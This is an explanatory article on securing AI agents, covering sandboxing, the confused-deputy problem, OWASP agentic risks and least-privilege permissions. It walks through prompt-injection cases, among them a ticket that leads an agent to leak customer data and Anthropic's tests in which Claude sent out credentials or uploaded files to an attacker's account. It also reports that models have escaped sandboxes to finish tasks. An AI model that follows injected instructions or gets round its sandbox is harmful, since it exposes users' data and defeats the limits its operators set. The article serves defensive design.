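# AI agents without sandboxes: four ways they fail and which layer should stop each

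## What an agent can do without a sandbox, and four ways it fails

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. The actions are tool calls, which are requests to run a command, query a database, send an email or use some other service. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process invoices, which requires access to files, data and accounts. That access also lets an agent do damage, even when it has permission for every step. For example, it can delete the wrong records because its instructions were vague, or send a customer list to a stranger because a web page contained an instruction to do so.

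Engineers traditionally run software they don't fully trust in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network and system functions the program can reach. An agent without a sandbox can reach anything its account can. Engineers disagree about whether the main protection for agents should be around the process, in the permissions, or in the training and supervision of the model. The best place may well depend on the kind of failure, so it helps to follow one agent and see how it fails.

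### One request, from question to action

A hypothetical company with 200,000 customers has a support agent that reads their tickets. The agent queries the customer database with a stored token, a secret string that the database accepts as proof of permission. It also writes notes for another agent, which pays refunds. The company pays its model provider for every model call.

A customer writes that she has paid twice for one order. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, combines her message with the company's standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends them to the model as a single text. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open a database itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool for looking up payments and gives her customer number.

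The harness recognises the request and passes it to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. They often connect over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for this purpose. The tool server attaches the stored token and sends the query. The database checks the token and returns the rows, and the harness adds them to the conversation and sends it back to the model. This time the model requests a tool that writes a note recording that the duplicate payment is confirmed and a refund is due. After one more round, the model writes a reply to the customer with no tool call, so the harness sends the reply and ends the loop. A few minutes later, the refund agent reads the note and pays the refund.

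All of the model's effects outside the conversation went through ordinary programs, any of which could have refused its requests. But the database could check only a token. It had no information about the ticket, so it would have accepted a query for all 200,000 customers as well as a query for one.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In the strict sense, a sandbox isolates a process. The operating system or a virtual machine blocks the program from opening files outside its folder or connecting to addresses that are not on an approved list. People who write about agents often use the word more loosely, for any enforced boundary around tools and data. A database account that can read only one customer's rows is a sandbox in the loose sense, although it doesn't isolate a process.

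Both uses appear in LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, a catalogue of risks and controls from a company that evaluates AI systems. One control calls for containers that run without root (administrator) privileges, under strict network limits, and with file access only to working directories. Another calls for "per-session sandboxes with separated permissions and memory", and for wiping state between tasks and users. Operating-system settings satisfy the first control but do much less for the second, which concerns whose data and permissions an agent carries from one job to the next.

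Much of the argument about sandboxing agents comes from this difference. Even if the support agent's process runs in a flawless container, it must still reach the tool server to do its job, and the tool server holds the token. A request for every customer's records therefore leaves through the one connection that the container must keep open, so the container would not have stopped the leak. The claim that a sandbox would have stopped it is true, almost by definition, if "sandbox" means any enforced boundary. The strict sense is more useful because it leaves "permissions" free as a name for the other boundaries.

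The container still prevents a lot of harm in other set-ups. Suppose the agent also has a tool for running commands, and the harness runs on an employee's laptop. Without a sandbox, a command from the model can read the employee's documents, use the passwords saved on the machine and send both to any address on the internet. It can also overwrite files unrelated to the task.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

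Those saved passwords are ambient authority, which is access a program has because of where it runs rather than because its task needs it. The most common example is keys in a program's environment, the settings it inherits when it starts. The support agent's token works in much the same way, because the agent uses it for every query, whichever customer wrote the ticket.

The problem with ambient authority is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system let the compiler write to its own directory so that it could keep a statistics file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file,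 the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing information.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own directory, and had no way to specify which to use. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into misusing its own access. UT Austin's lecture slides on the same example, *Confused Deputy*, attribute the problem to "too much ambient authority".

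Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The user would have no capability for the billing file, and so could not give the compiler one.

An agent is in the compiler's position, but its instructions and data are harder to tell apart. The compiler received the file name as a separate item, so a programmer could at least tell which part of the input came from the user. A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's ticket and the database rows in one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits this by putting text into the model's input that makes the model depart from its operator's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies that text. In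 indirect prompt injection, the text is in content that the agent reads, such as a ticket or a web page, and the model follows it as if its user had written it. The attacker doesn't need a login at the company because the agent already has one.

### Seven places for a limit

The double-payment request passed through several programs and checks on its way from the model's text to the customer's bank account. Each is a layer where someone can enforce a limit. There are seven layers, counting the model at one end and the provider's bill at the other.

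| Layer | A possible limit on the support agent |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Training makes the model less likely to request a bulk export or to follow instructions in a ticket |
| Harness | The loop stops after 20 turns, and large refunds wait for an employee |
| Tool server | The only query on offer looks up the customer who wrote the ticket |
| Credential | The token allows reading, on two tables, for one hour |
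| Data store | The database returns at most 50 rows per query and refuses deletions |
| Operating system and network | The process can open its own folder and connect only to the tool server and the model provider |
| Provider's billing | The provider rejects model calls once the month's budget is gone |

Training at the model layer changes how often an agent makes a bad request, while limits at the other layers act on the request once it exists. A row limit in a database, for example, has the same effect however persuasive the ticket was. LatticeFlow's automated checks for agents built on Anthropic's Claude show how easily these two kinds of protection get confused. One check tests whether the agent's standing instructions include treating natural-language input as untrusted, and another tests whether the network settings allow connections only to approved destinations. The model may not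 follow the instruction, but the network restriction applies whatever the model outputs.

An agent's tools can also have ordinary software bugs. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that developers write these tools in many programming languages and frameworks, and that the tools expose the model to classic software threats such as broken access control and SQL injection (input that a database mistakenly runs as a command). A bug in the tool server can therefore defeat the limits the server enforces.

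### Four failures of one agent

Suppose the company has set none of the limits in the table. The token can read and write everything, the loop can run indefinitely, and nobody checks the notes.

**An over-broad tool call.** A customer asks whether other people have had the same double charge. The model requests payment records without restricting the query to her account. The token permits this, so the database returns the records of all 200,000 customers, and the reply includes a few of their names.

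**An injected instruction.** An attacker opens a ticket containing text that looks like an instruction from the company. The model follows it, uses the company's token to fetch another customer's address and payment history, and includes them in its reply to the attacker.

**A runaway loop** can start when a lookup fails because the customer's account has moved to another system. The model repeats the call with a small change, gets the same error and tries again. The harness resends the growing conversation each time, so later attempts cost more. The loop continues until someone notices the charges.

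**Corrupted shared state.** A customer writes that someone on the phone promised a refund, and the support agent records the refund as approved in a note. The refund agent has no other information, so it pays the refund. The note stays in the customer's file, where later sessions of both agents treat it as fact.

Of these four failures, only injection usually needs an attacker, and even an innocent line in a forwarded email, written for some other reader, can occasionally have the same effect. The over-broad query, the loop and the false note all happen with honest customers and a model working much as usual, so a filter for malicious tickets would not stop them. PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops*, a security vendor's description of the problem, describes how two agents can keep each other busy while each follows its instructions precisely. On this account, the runaway cases all have "no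 upper bound at any layer", whether on budget, number of calls, length of session or round trips between agents.

An attacker can also cause the other failures deliberately, and the failures can combine. A training lesson from Snyk, another security company, features a help-desk agent much like this one. Its tool can fetch any customer's record, though the task needs only the record behind the ticket. The wording of a ticket leads the agent to retrieve a full profile, with billing history and internal notes, and to draft an email that sends it out. The agent is allowed to query records and to draft emails, but doing one after the other causes the harm. The injection would have achieved far less with a narrower tool. The over-broad query about double charges involved no malice, but it has the same structure as Hardy's compiler story. The customer had no right to other people's records, and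 the company's token supplied the access.

### Where the OWASP list puts them

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software security risks, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), gives a named incident or exploit for six of the ten entries. The four failures do not correspond neatly to the entries.

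Injection comes closest to having its own entry, ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack), in which an attacker uses natural-language input to change the agent's goal. The credential misuse that follows can also fall under ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse). *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates ASI03 with a confused deputy. A coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, a site that hosts source code, and the token leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handoff between them. An attacker then sends that agent a request, and the agent makes a private repository public or deletes it.

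The over-broad query belongs under ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, which covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool harmfully while staying within its permissions. LatticeFlow's version of the entry lists ambiguous instructions among the causes, so the category doesn't require an attacker. Runaway loops apparently belong there too. *OWASP ASI02*, by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues for the monitoring company Galileo, reports that OWASP calls them "loop amplification" and counts them as tool misuse, with a link to Resource Overload in its companion catalogue of threats. OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models gives the problem its own category, unbounded consumption, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* includes in its summary of the 2026 edition.

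The entry that covers corrupted shared state depends on who caused it. ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning, covers false content that adversaries plant in what an agent stores or retrieves. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, attributes the problem to agents that carry untrusted input forward instead of only processing it. No adversary planted the mistaken refund note, so it fits better under ASI08, Cascading Failures, where a single fault spreads from agent to agent. ASI08 is one of the four entries for which Sotiropoulos and colleagues name no incident. In the hypothetical example in Sotiropoulos's slides, a detection agent raises a false alarm and other agents shut down healthy systems in response.

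These categories help name a risk but are less useful for deciding where to stop it. ASI02 covers both over-broad queries and runaway loops, but neither a cap on rows nor a cap on turns would stop both, because a loop can consist of small queries and an enormous query can take a single turn. OWASP's more recent work favours limits outside the model but doesn't settle which ones. OWASP (2026) checked the new edition of its language-model list against thousands of real incidents, and Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its work needs, now ranks third. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, says in the announcement that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk, and that the work is "to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". A container around the process or a narrower token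 could do that.

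## The case for isolating the agent's process

The support agent's company can't list in advance everything that might make the agent misbehave. A customer might phrase a request badly, an attacker might plant an instruction, or the model might take a strange route to a reasonable goal. People who favour isolation argue that the company doesn't need the list, because if the agent's process can't open a file or connect to an address, it doesn't matter what made the agent try.

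The fullest statement of this view is *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with agents' abilities and access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, and now it routinely grants that access. Training and supervision still don't prevent every bad action, so Anthropic wants a limit on the damage that holds when they fail. For example, "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated", whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

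Such limits are useful with both capable and weak models. Anthropic argues that capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways round restrictions, and reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Willison (2026) points out in *External sandboxes for coding agents* that a sandbox doesn't rely on any model's judgment, which matters to people who run small, cheap models that are easier to fool.

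A sandboxed agent also needs less supervision. In an illustrative snapshot of coding agents at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox and needed no approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

### Files, network, settings and credentials

Isolation matters most for agents that can run commands, such as a coding agent on a developer's laptop. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the company's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them. It requires three controls that block such an agent from writing files outside a working folder, connecting to unapproved addresses, and changing its own configuration files. It recommends several more, including keeping credentials away from the agent.

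Writing outside the working folder is dangerous partly because a computer runs some files automatically. Opening a terminal, for example, runs the commands in a start-up file. An agent that can edit that file can add a command that later runs with the developer's full access. NVIDIA recommends but does not require blocking reads outside the folder, although laptops often hold keys and passwords in ordinary files.

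Egress control limits the damage if the agent reads a secret anyway. The sandbox lets the process reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays its traffic and refuses any destination not on an approved list. This keeps the agent from sending data to a stranger's server and keeps an attacker from controlling the laptop remotely. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the company's network policy for its own use of Codex, its coding agent, allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

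These lists are harder to enforce than they look, because a computer must look up each name to find the machine behind it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in virtual machines, lists the look-up system as a known weak point because it can carry data out. NVIDIA recommends restricting look-ups to trusted servers.

The control on configuration files is necessary because many of them are in the working folder, where the agent can otherwise write freely. These files can define hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically on certain events, and list MCP servers to start. The harness often runs both outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit its own settings can therefore get a command to run outside the sandbox, and a poisoned settings file in a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project. NVIDIA wants developers to change these files by hand, with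 no option to approve an agent's change. Codex makes its settings folder read-only by default, even in a writable project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Credentials need to be restricted separately because a new sandbox can inherit the host's permissions and keys. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and supplying only those the task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens from a separate program. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

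Willison's prototypes can keep keys out of the sandbox, so the agent has none to steal. A program in the sandbox sends a request without a key, and the proxy outside checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request.

Secrets and code from earlier jobs can build up in a long-lived sandbox. NVIDIA recommends destroying and rebuilding it on a schedule, or after every task. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents on company servers, calls for a new sandbox in each session, because a sandbox kept after one user finishes can pass that user's material to the next.

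### Why the operating system should enforce the limits

The harness could apply file and network rules itself, because it carries out the tool calls. That can work for a tool that looks up one payment, but works badly for one that runs commands.

Suppose the harness approves a command to run a project's tests. The test program starts a second program, which starts a third, and the third connects to an unknown address. The harness checked only the original command. The later programs are subprocesses (programs started by other programs), and they don't need the harness's permission for anything. According to NVIDIA's guidance, the application can't see or control what happens once a subprocess takes over.

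Each of those programs needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The kernel applies the sandbox's rules to the first process and to every process that descends from it, so the connection to the unknown address fails no matter how many programs the original command started along the way. Attackers often get past tool-call checks by using a permitted program to run a forbidden one, but the checks can also fail without an attacker. Coding agents write and run throwaway scripts as part of their normal work, and the command that starts a script is little guide to what the script will do.

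However, an operating-system rule covers only the processes inside the sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says sandboxing is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", so every route to a file or network must pass through the boundary. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers commands and the processes they start, but the built-in file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it, according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. A setting that stops commands from reading a folder doesn't stop the file-reading tool, which has separate permission rules. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts.

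### What a sandbox shares with the host

Anything a sandbox shares with its host machine is a possible way out. The lightest sandboxes, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, restrict an ordinary process. Like standard containers, they share the host's kernel. Since that kernel enforces the limits, a bug in it may let a program break them.

gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles the container's requests itself, so the code inside can reach less of the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes control of that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

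| Kind of sandbox | What enforces the limits | What it shares with the host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox, such as Seatbelt or bubblewrap | The host's kernel | The kernel |
| gVisor | A second kernel, running as a program | The kernel, but with less of it exposed |
| Virtual machine, such as Firecracker or Kata Containers | The hypervisor, with a separate kernel inside | The hypervisor and the hardware |

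NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation and regards gVisor as an intermediate measure. However, not all isolation methods can be ranked simply by strength. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for macOS, describes containers as weaker than small virtual machines but does not make the same claim about Seatbelt. A process under Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but Seatbelt also enforces a detailed policy inside that kernel, so whether it is weaker than a virtual machine depends on which attacks the user expects.

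Speed is a fairly weak reason to avoid stronger isolation, at least for an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, found that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. File reads slowed by 20 to 40 percent, but this had little effect on the agent's response times. The slowdown matters more when an agent creates a sandbox for each short job. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter Linux sandbox, argues that the overhead of a container or virtual machine can be out of proportion to a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds.

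Anthropic uses all three kinds. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after the session. Claude Code runs on a developer's machine and uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, uses a virtual machine with access to a folder the user selects. Anthropic chose the stricter boundary for Cowork because office workers are less able than developers to judge whether a command is safe.

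The virtual machine also caused problems. Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside it, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside but kept running code inside. Customers' security teams also found that the monitoring software on their computers couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

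### How many agents use a sandbox by default

Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, compared four widely used coding agents in October 2026 and found that all had a built-in sandbox. Codex turns it on by default, and so does Cursor in its recommended mode. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot leave it off until the user enables it. All four use process sandboxes, but their defaults vary. For example, Codex blocks the network, while Cursor allows connections to common sources of software packages.

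*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex's developers had invested the most in sandboxing. Other agents leave isolation to the user. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code but no operating-system isolation of its own, so it relies on the environment the user runs it in. Pi, a smaller agent, has no built-in isolation either but supports optional extensions.

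An enabled sandbox can still have large gaps. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes a September 2026 test in which the firm turned off approval prompts and told agents to attack four sandboxes in six ways. None of the sandboxes blocked everything. Claude Code's was strong against writes outside the folder, but the agent read a file of fake API keys and sent it to an outside server. According to its documentation, the list of approved domains starts empty, but the permission mode decides what happens to other addresses, so turning off the prompts may explain the open network. In one of TNG's own sandboxes, a destructive command wiped the container's files but left the host untouched. TNG developed two of the four products, including the one with the best reported results, so its comparison isn't neutral. Its conclusion that an imperfect sandbox is better than none doesn't depend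 on which product did best.

Sandboxes also failed more seriously in 2026, when operators misconfigured some and agents escaped from others. How strong a sandbox should be depends on its use. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's survey, suggests that off-the-shelf products may be enough for local coding agents, but that tests of an AI's hacking abilities need a whole set of security systems.

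### Where Anthropic's boundaries failed

Sandbox makers rarely document their products in enough detail for outsiders to know how far to trust them, as Willison (2026) complained while praising Anthropic's account of its own products. That account is useful partly because it includes the products' failures. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and other established components held up, while the newer software around them was weaker.

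Some failures happened before the boundary was in place. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which code ran before the user had answered. In the most direct case, a project that a developer had copied from elsewhere contained a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the settings during start-up and ran the hook, which let the file's author run commands on the developer's machine. Anthropic fixed each vulnerability by delaying reading and running a project's configuration until the user accepts the trust prompt.

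An internal exercise in February 2026 revealed another weakness. A researcher sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, disguised as a routine request from a colleague. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences rely on what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the instruction came from the employee. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't measure how often such attacks work in general, but it shows that a defence based on the user's intentions can fail when an attacker deceives the user.

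Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing connections are effective in this situation. But according to the Claude Code Docs, commands can read the usual cloud credentials file by default, even with Claude Code's sandbox turned on. Unless the user changes that setting, only the limit on outgoing connections can stop the theft.

The network rule failed in a third case, which an outside party reported to Anthropic. Cowork's proxy had to allow connections to Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude. An attacker's file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address, so the files were stolen even though, according to Anthropic, the sandbox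 worked perfectly.

Anthropic had thought of the approved list as a filter on destinations, but it now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address, including functions nobody considered when approving it. The company added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry that machine's own session token. The proxy is necessary because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

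### Misuse of permitted tools and credentials

The upload through Anthropic's API illustrates the main objection to isolation. An agent needs some tools, keys and connections to do its job, and it can misuse any that the boundary lets it use. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar recommends sandboxing but says it does not protect against this kind of abuse. An agent that legitimately has secrets and internet access can still leak those secrets. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) makes a similar point about containers and small virtual machines, in which an agent with too many permissions "still holds every key it was handed".

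For the hypothetical support agent, this objection applies to the runaway loop and the false refund note as well as the leak of customer records. The loop calls the model provider, which the sandbox must allow, and the note goes through the tool for writing notes. NVIDIA's guidance isn't meant to cover all such cases, and it leaves the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output to the user.

Defenders of isolation can reply that credentials and network routes can also go behind the boundary. Willison's proxy does this for keys, so an attacker who controls the agent for ten minutes can't copy a key and use it for the next month. But the agent still writes the request, including its address, and McKerchar warns that a compromised agent could make a general-purpose proxy send the key to the attacker. The proxy therefore needs to send each key only to its approved destination.

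Even that leaves a gap, which *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents, calls a confused-deputy problem within a single domain. A proxy may allow a GitHub key to go only to GitHub, but the agent could still use it there to publish a company's private code. The destination is correct, as it was in Cowork's case, but here the key is correct too. Anthropic's fix for Cowork worked because only one account was legitimate, so the proxy could reject every other key. It wouldn't stop an agent from misusing the legitimate key.

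McKerchar's stronger version of the reply is a sealed tool. The agent chooses a named operation, such as listing a firewall's rules, and supplies its parameters. A separate process holds the key, builds the request in a fixed form, sends it to a fixed destination and returns only the result. The agent can't change the address or see the key. This approach is less flexible, because developers must define each operation in advance and the agent can't explore a new service by itself. McKerchar found no one project that provided the whole arrangement, and suggests starting with a company's three to five most sensitive connections.

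A sealed tool is only as safe as the operations it offers. The support agent's tool server already keeps the database token from the model, but the over-broad query still succeeds because both the tool and the token allow it.

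## The case for limiting the agent's permissions

The support agent's over-broad query would fail if the agent's token could read only one customer's payments. The company could make this change without a stronger container or a better model. People who favour limiting permissions think most agent failures happen because someone gave the agent more access than its task needs, and should be fixed by reducing that access.

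*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T is the set of tools, E is the environment the tools run in, and P is the agent's authority and privileges. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum for the task and the agent can exercise the excess through its tools, particularly when untrusted text influences the tool calls. The notation is informal and Goel proves nothing with it, but it links the harm a mistake can do to P.

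In this account, an agent can have excess authority for two reasons. Someone may have given it too powerful a tool, such as a command line when it only needs to read files. Or it may have ambient authority, as Hardy's compiler did.

Goel also describes a development agent that runs in a sandboxed container but can start the company's release pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes its software. The pipeline runs outside the container, with production credentials. If a malicious comment in the code leads the agent to start a deployment, the container doesn't stop it, so the company needs to limit what the agent may start.

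### A small test of four defences

Goel built an agent on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, and gave it five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, sending web requests and running a pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with one. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading a secret or using a privileged tool it didn't need.

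| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs | Task success | Change in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent uses the shell when file tools would do | A list of allowed tools | 40% to 0% | 70% to 60% | +36.4 s |
| The agent follows instructions injected into project files | A content filter | 90% to 50% | 100% to 100% | +3,218.6 s |
| The agent reaches secrets in its environment variables | Removing the secrets from the environment | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% | +22.7 s |
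| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check | 100% to 0% | 100% to 100% | −207.9 s |

The three defences that reduced unsafe runs to zero restricted what the agent could use or do. The content filter tried to clean up what the agent read without limiting what it could do, and half the runs were still unsafe. According to Goel, this is because injected instructions are hard to tell from legitimate text when they appear in material the task requires. The third scenario is probably the best evidence for limiting permissions. Task success stayed at 100% after the secrets were removed, so the agent had never needed them.

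The times are harder to interpret because Goel doesn't specify whether they are per run or totals for ten runs. The filter's extra 54 minutes would be a very long delay for one run, but a more moderate one spread over ten. Goel attributes the delay to retries around filtered content. The policy check saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory calls.

Ten runs are too few to show that a defence always works. A defence that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of ten clean runs. If the defences did nothing, differences as large as those in the first two scenarios would still appear about 9% and 14% of the time, respectively. The fall from ten unsafe runs to none in the other two scenarios is very unlikely to be chance. The drop in task success from 70% to 60% is a difference of one run.

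Goel offers the test as an illustration. It uses one model and pairs a synthetic scenario for each risk with a defence aimed at that risk. It does not show how such defences would perform in production, where agents need broader authority for legitimate work.

### Least privilege, access lists and capabilities

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, apply it to agents at five levels:

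- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen
- which customer, recipient or amount the call names
- how much data comes back to the model
- how much authority the agent passes to another agent

A company that stops at the first level can remove every dangerous-looking tool and still lose its customer list through the payment lookup.

Many systems enforce permissions with access lists, which name the accounts that may use a resource such as a database table. Any customer might write a ticket, so the support agent must be on the list for every customer's records, and the list can't stop it from querying the wrong customer's. Grouping accounts into roles doesn't help much. In nearly the same example, Surapani and colleagues find a "support assistant" role too coarse because the right permissions vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the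 sensitivity of the data.

A rule based on attributes can be finer-grained, for example by allowing a lookup only if the record belongs to the customer who opened the ticket. But something other than the model has to supply the customer's identity, because otherwise the rule relies on the component it is supposed to restrict.

Hardy's capabilities remove the need for the list. When a ticket arrives, the ticket system could create a reference that opens one customer's payments and attach it to the session. The agent would have no reference to anyone else's payments, so it couldn't open them even if a ticket persuaded it to try. An agent can also narrow a capability before passing it to another agent. Macaroons, a kind of token, let a holder add restrictions that later holders can't remove. The support agent could give a helper agent a token that covers one order and expires in five minutes.

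Capabilities can still be too broad. For example, a reference to the whole email service lets an agent email anyone. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applied the capability approach all the way from the human user to the final tool.

### Credentials that carry less

Anyone who holds an ordinary API key can use it, often until someone cancels it. A scoped credential is valid only for certain actions and data, and for a limited time. How much this helps depends on the scopes the service offers. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, can grant permission to send email, but ordinary scopes don't limit that permission to a particular recipient or task.

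Goel's example of an office assistant shows why an agent's permissions should also depend on who is making the request. The assistant has access to source code across the company. An employee who can't open a repository asks the assistant to fetch a file from it, and the assistant does so with its own credentials. An on-behalf-of token would prevent this, because it gives the agent no more access than the person making the request has. But the company then has to run a system for issuing and renewing tokens, and the agent can do less by itself.

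An on-behalf-of token still gives the agent all of its user's access. If an administrator asks an agent to summarise a web page, an instruction hidden in the page could make the agent use any of the administrator's rights. The agent should therefore have only the access that the user has and the task needs. Cloud providers have partly adopted this approach. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* advises companies to check each call against a policy and to pass along both the agent's identity and the user's context.

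A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful, but the token can still outlive its task or expire halfway through. Surapani and colleagues discuss issuing authority just in time, when a particular call needs it. The agent must already have one credential to request another, so they separate the credential that proves which program is asking from the one that permits the action. Without that separation, the first credential would permit every action the agent could request.

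Governments have begun to recommend similar measures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, including CISA, the US cyber security agency. It advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. It also recommends a distinct identity for each agent, as Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports. If five agents share one key, nobody can narrow or cancel just one agent's access, and the logs don't show which agent acted. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

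Technical standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a project on agent identity in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues). According to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and NIST plans a demonstration.

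### What the support agent needs

The double-payment ticket is simple enough to work out the permissions in full.

| Step | Grant | Withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the ticket | This ticket and its earlier messages | Other customers' tickets |
| Look up payments | Dates, amounts and status for this customer | Other customers, card details and all changes |
| Write to the refund agent | Adding one note about this order | Editing old notes or marking a refund as approved |
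| Reply | One message to the customer on the ticket | Choosing another recipient or attaching files |

All four permissions should end when the ticket closes. The ticket system fills in the customer number and the reply address, so the model can't change either. The company can enforce the payment limit in the tool server, in the token or through database roles.

With these permissions, the query for 200,000 customers fails. The attacker's ticket also fails, because it opens only the attacker's own records. This assumes that the ticket system verifies who wrote the ticket. If it identifies the writer by the sender's address on an email, someone who fakes a customer's address gets that customer's permissions.

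The limits do less for the other two failures. A runaway loop repeats a call that the agent is allowed to make, so the limits don't stop it. The agent can also still write that someone promised a refund, even though it can no longer mark one as approved.

Limiting the agent's permissions also makes it less useful. The agent can no longer answer the customer who asked whether other people had the same double charge, though the question was reasonable. The company could add a tool that returns only a count, but someone has to think of that and build it.

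### Tools granted one step at a time

Fixed permissions leave the refund note available while the agent is still reading the ticket. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a system from Fujitsu, is designed to grant each tool only at the step that needs it. Before deployment, it examines the agent's code and test runs, lists the agent's tools and labels each one low-risk or high-risk. By default, tools that make lasting changes are high-risk and tools that only read are low-risk.

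The model first proposes its next calls. If all are low-risk, every low-risk tool stays available. If all are high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed to use. If the batch is mixed, the low-risk calls run first and the high-risk calls wait for a later step. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, because an injected instruction may already have influenced that reasoning.

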